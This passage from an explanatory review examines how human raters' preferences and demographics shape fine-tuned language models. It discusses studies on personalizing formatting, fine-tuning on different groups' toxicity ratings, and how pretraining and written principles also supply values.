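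A developer can restore some of the lost preference by personalizing the model. Movva and colleagues estimated each annotator's personal weights for formatting from up to 16 of their conversations, which improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. When they had only a few conversations, choosing ones whose responses differed clearly in format helped. They personalized formatting but not political content, to avoid giving people only views they already hold.

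### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied how ratings affect the models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each scored five AI responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering, so some were likely to be offensive. About three people scored each of the 1,761 responses. In roughly 85% of cases, the raters did not all give the same score.

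Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a model of the odds of giving a higher score, so they probably describe differences in those odds rather than in the scores themselves. If so, when half of women score a response above a certain level of toxicity, about 45% of men would.

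The team then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and about 5 points higher for models trained on white participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

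The differences were statistically significant across the seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so we can't tell from the test whether another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. Some of the gap may also come from differences in how harshly people rate, which don't automatically cancel out when people score responses one at a time. GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the liberal and white participants, although its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

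Other experiments used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied the rating scale and the method for handling disagreement. Negative numbers mean the models were less toxic after fine-tuning than before.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
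| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each response | −0.158 |
| First rater's score for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote, but the training sets they compared also differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 examples, compared with at most 1,761 when each response supplies one example and about 260 when only responses with complete agreement are kept. The two-point scale also has fewer examples because it leaves out neutral ratings.

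Comparing the average rating with the first rater's score is fairer, since both give one example per response. The average did much better (−0.229 against −0.146), as expected if averaging removes noise and personal taste. It also did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average hides disagreement. The results therefore support using several raters more than they support preserving the disagreement among them.

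The training algorithm had a larger effect than the choice of rater group. With the same data, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced it by 0.020. Training on ratings of one quality could also affect another. Models trained only on toxicity ratings improved by 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as models trained on emotional awareness ratings (0.083).

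### Whether groups explain differences between raters

Raj looked for group differences in how PRISM participants use the rating scale and found almost none. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After a correction for multiple tests, the only remaining relationship was between gender and people's offsets, or how high their scores tend to be. Gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Errors in the estimated offsets make this figure slightly too low. Even if everyone had given only six scores, the minimum in the data, gender would explain only about 3% of the true variance.

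Movva and colleagues found that preferences for particular features in Community Alignment varied with country, politics, education, gender and age. For example, people with different politics differed over sustainability and over cultural or spiritual reflections, and people in different countries differed over traditional, cautious advice. The formulas behind these tests have no term for the individual annotator, so a few very active people could produce what looks like a group difference. The researchers also report the statistical significance of the differences, but not their size.

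These findings are compatible, partly because Raj's offsets and slopes describe how people use a scale, not which responses they prefer. Two groups could give equally high scores on average and still disagree about which response is better in every pair. The topic matters too, since all of Ali's prompts were about gender, whereas PRISM covers a much wider range of topics.

The other reason is that a difference can be too small to predict what one person will do but large enough to change the average of a group. For two equally large groups whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the share of the variance that group membership explains is

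$$\eta^2 = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

A share of 1.8% corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group will score higher only 58% of the time. But with 500 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap is easy to detect.

The same arithmetic applies to tastes, which do affect choices. In the earlier example, raters' weights for length had a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gap of 0.27 standard deviations is about 0.13. If a developer hires from only one of the two groups while users come equally from both, the learned weight will be off by about 0.07, close to the standard error for a pool of 40 people.

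Group membership can explain more of the variation on divisive political questions. In the 2024 survey of Malaysian youth, respondents nationwide were almost evenly split over privileges for the Bumiputera. Chua and colleagues report that 73% of Malay respondents supported continued privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. If these were two separate groups of equal size, group membership would explain about 15% of the variance in support, far more than 1.8%, but most of the variation would still be within the groups.

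Ali and colleagues also found much disagreement within groups. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they compared. Information about groups can help a developer check whether the raters resemble the users, but it is a poor guide to what a particular rater prefers.

### Values that come from elsewhere

Labels are only one source of a model's values. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text probably influences a model's ideological leanings more than preference data does. Pretraining also limits what labels can change, because the penalty in the last stage of training keeps the model close to its starting point.

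Developers choose the goals that raters apply. Chalkidis found that the goals for all six model families were some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, a framework that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. For half of the families, the company never stated who had chosen the goals, and few companies explained which goal should take priority when two conflict. Developers also control which prompts raters see. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from people who used its models through an online test page, while Anthropic and Meta had raters write their own.

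Written rules vary in how much they leave to the rater's judgment. Coyne points out that an instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" contains almost none of the designers' preferences, so whoever applies it has to supply their own. The principles in Constitutional AI are more specific and do contain the designers' preferences, but the language model that applies them still relies on the meanings and moral intuitions in its pretraining data. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, it contrasted the explicit values in its constitution with values "determined implicitly" by human feedback. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as a representative sample of the public, chooses the principles.

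Chalkidis describes deliberative alignment, a method for models that reason before they answer. Developers train the model on generated reasoning as well as answers. Unlike a preference label, this reasoning shows why an answer is appropriate. That may help the model with cases that no rater has judged, although the model can still apply the reasons in ways the developer did not intend.

Raters probably have the most influence on choices that the written rules don't cover. For example, a rule may require a model to refuse a dangerous request but not specify whether the refusal should be two sentences long or a list with headings.
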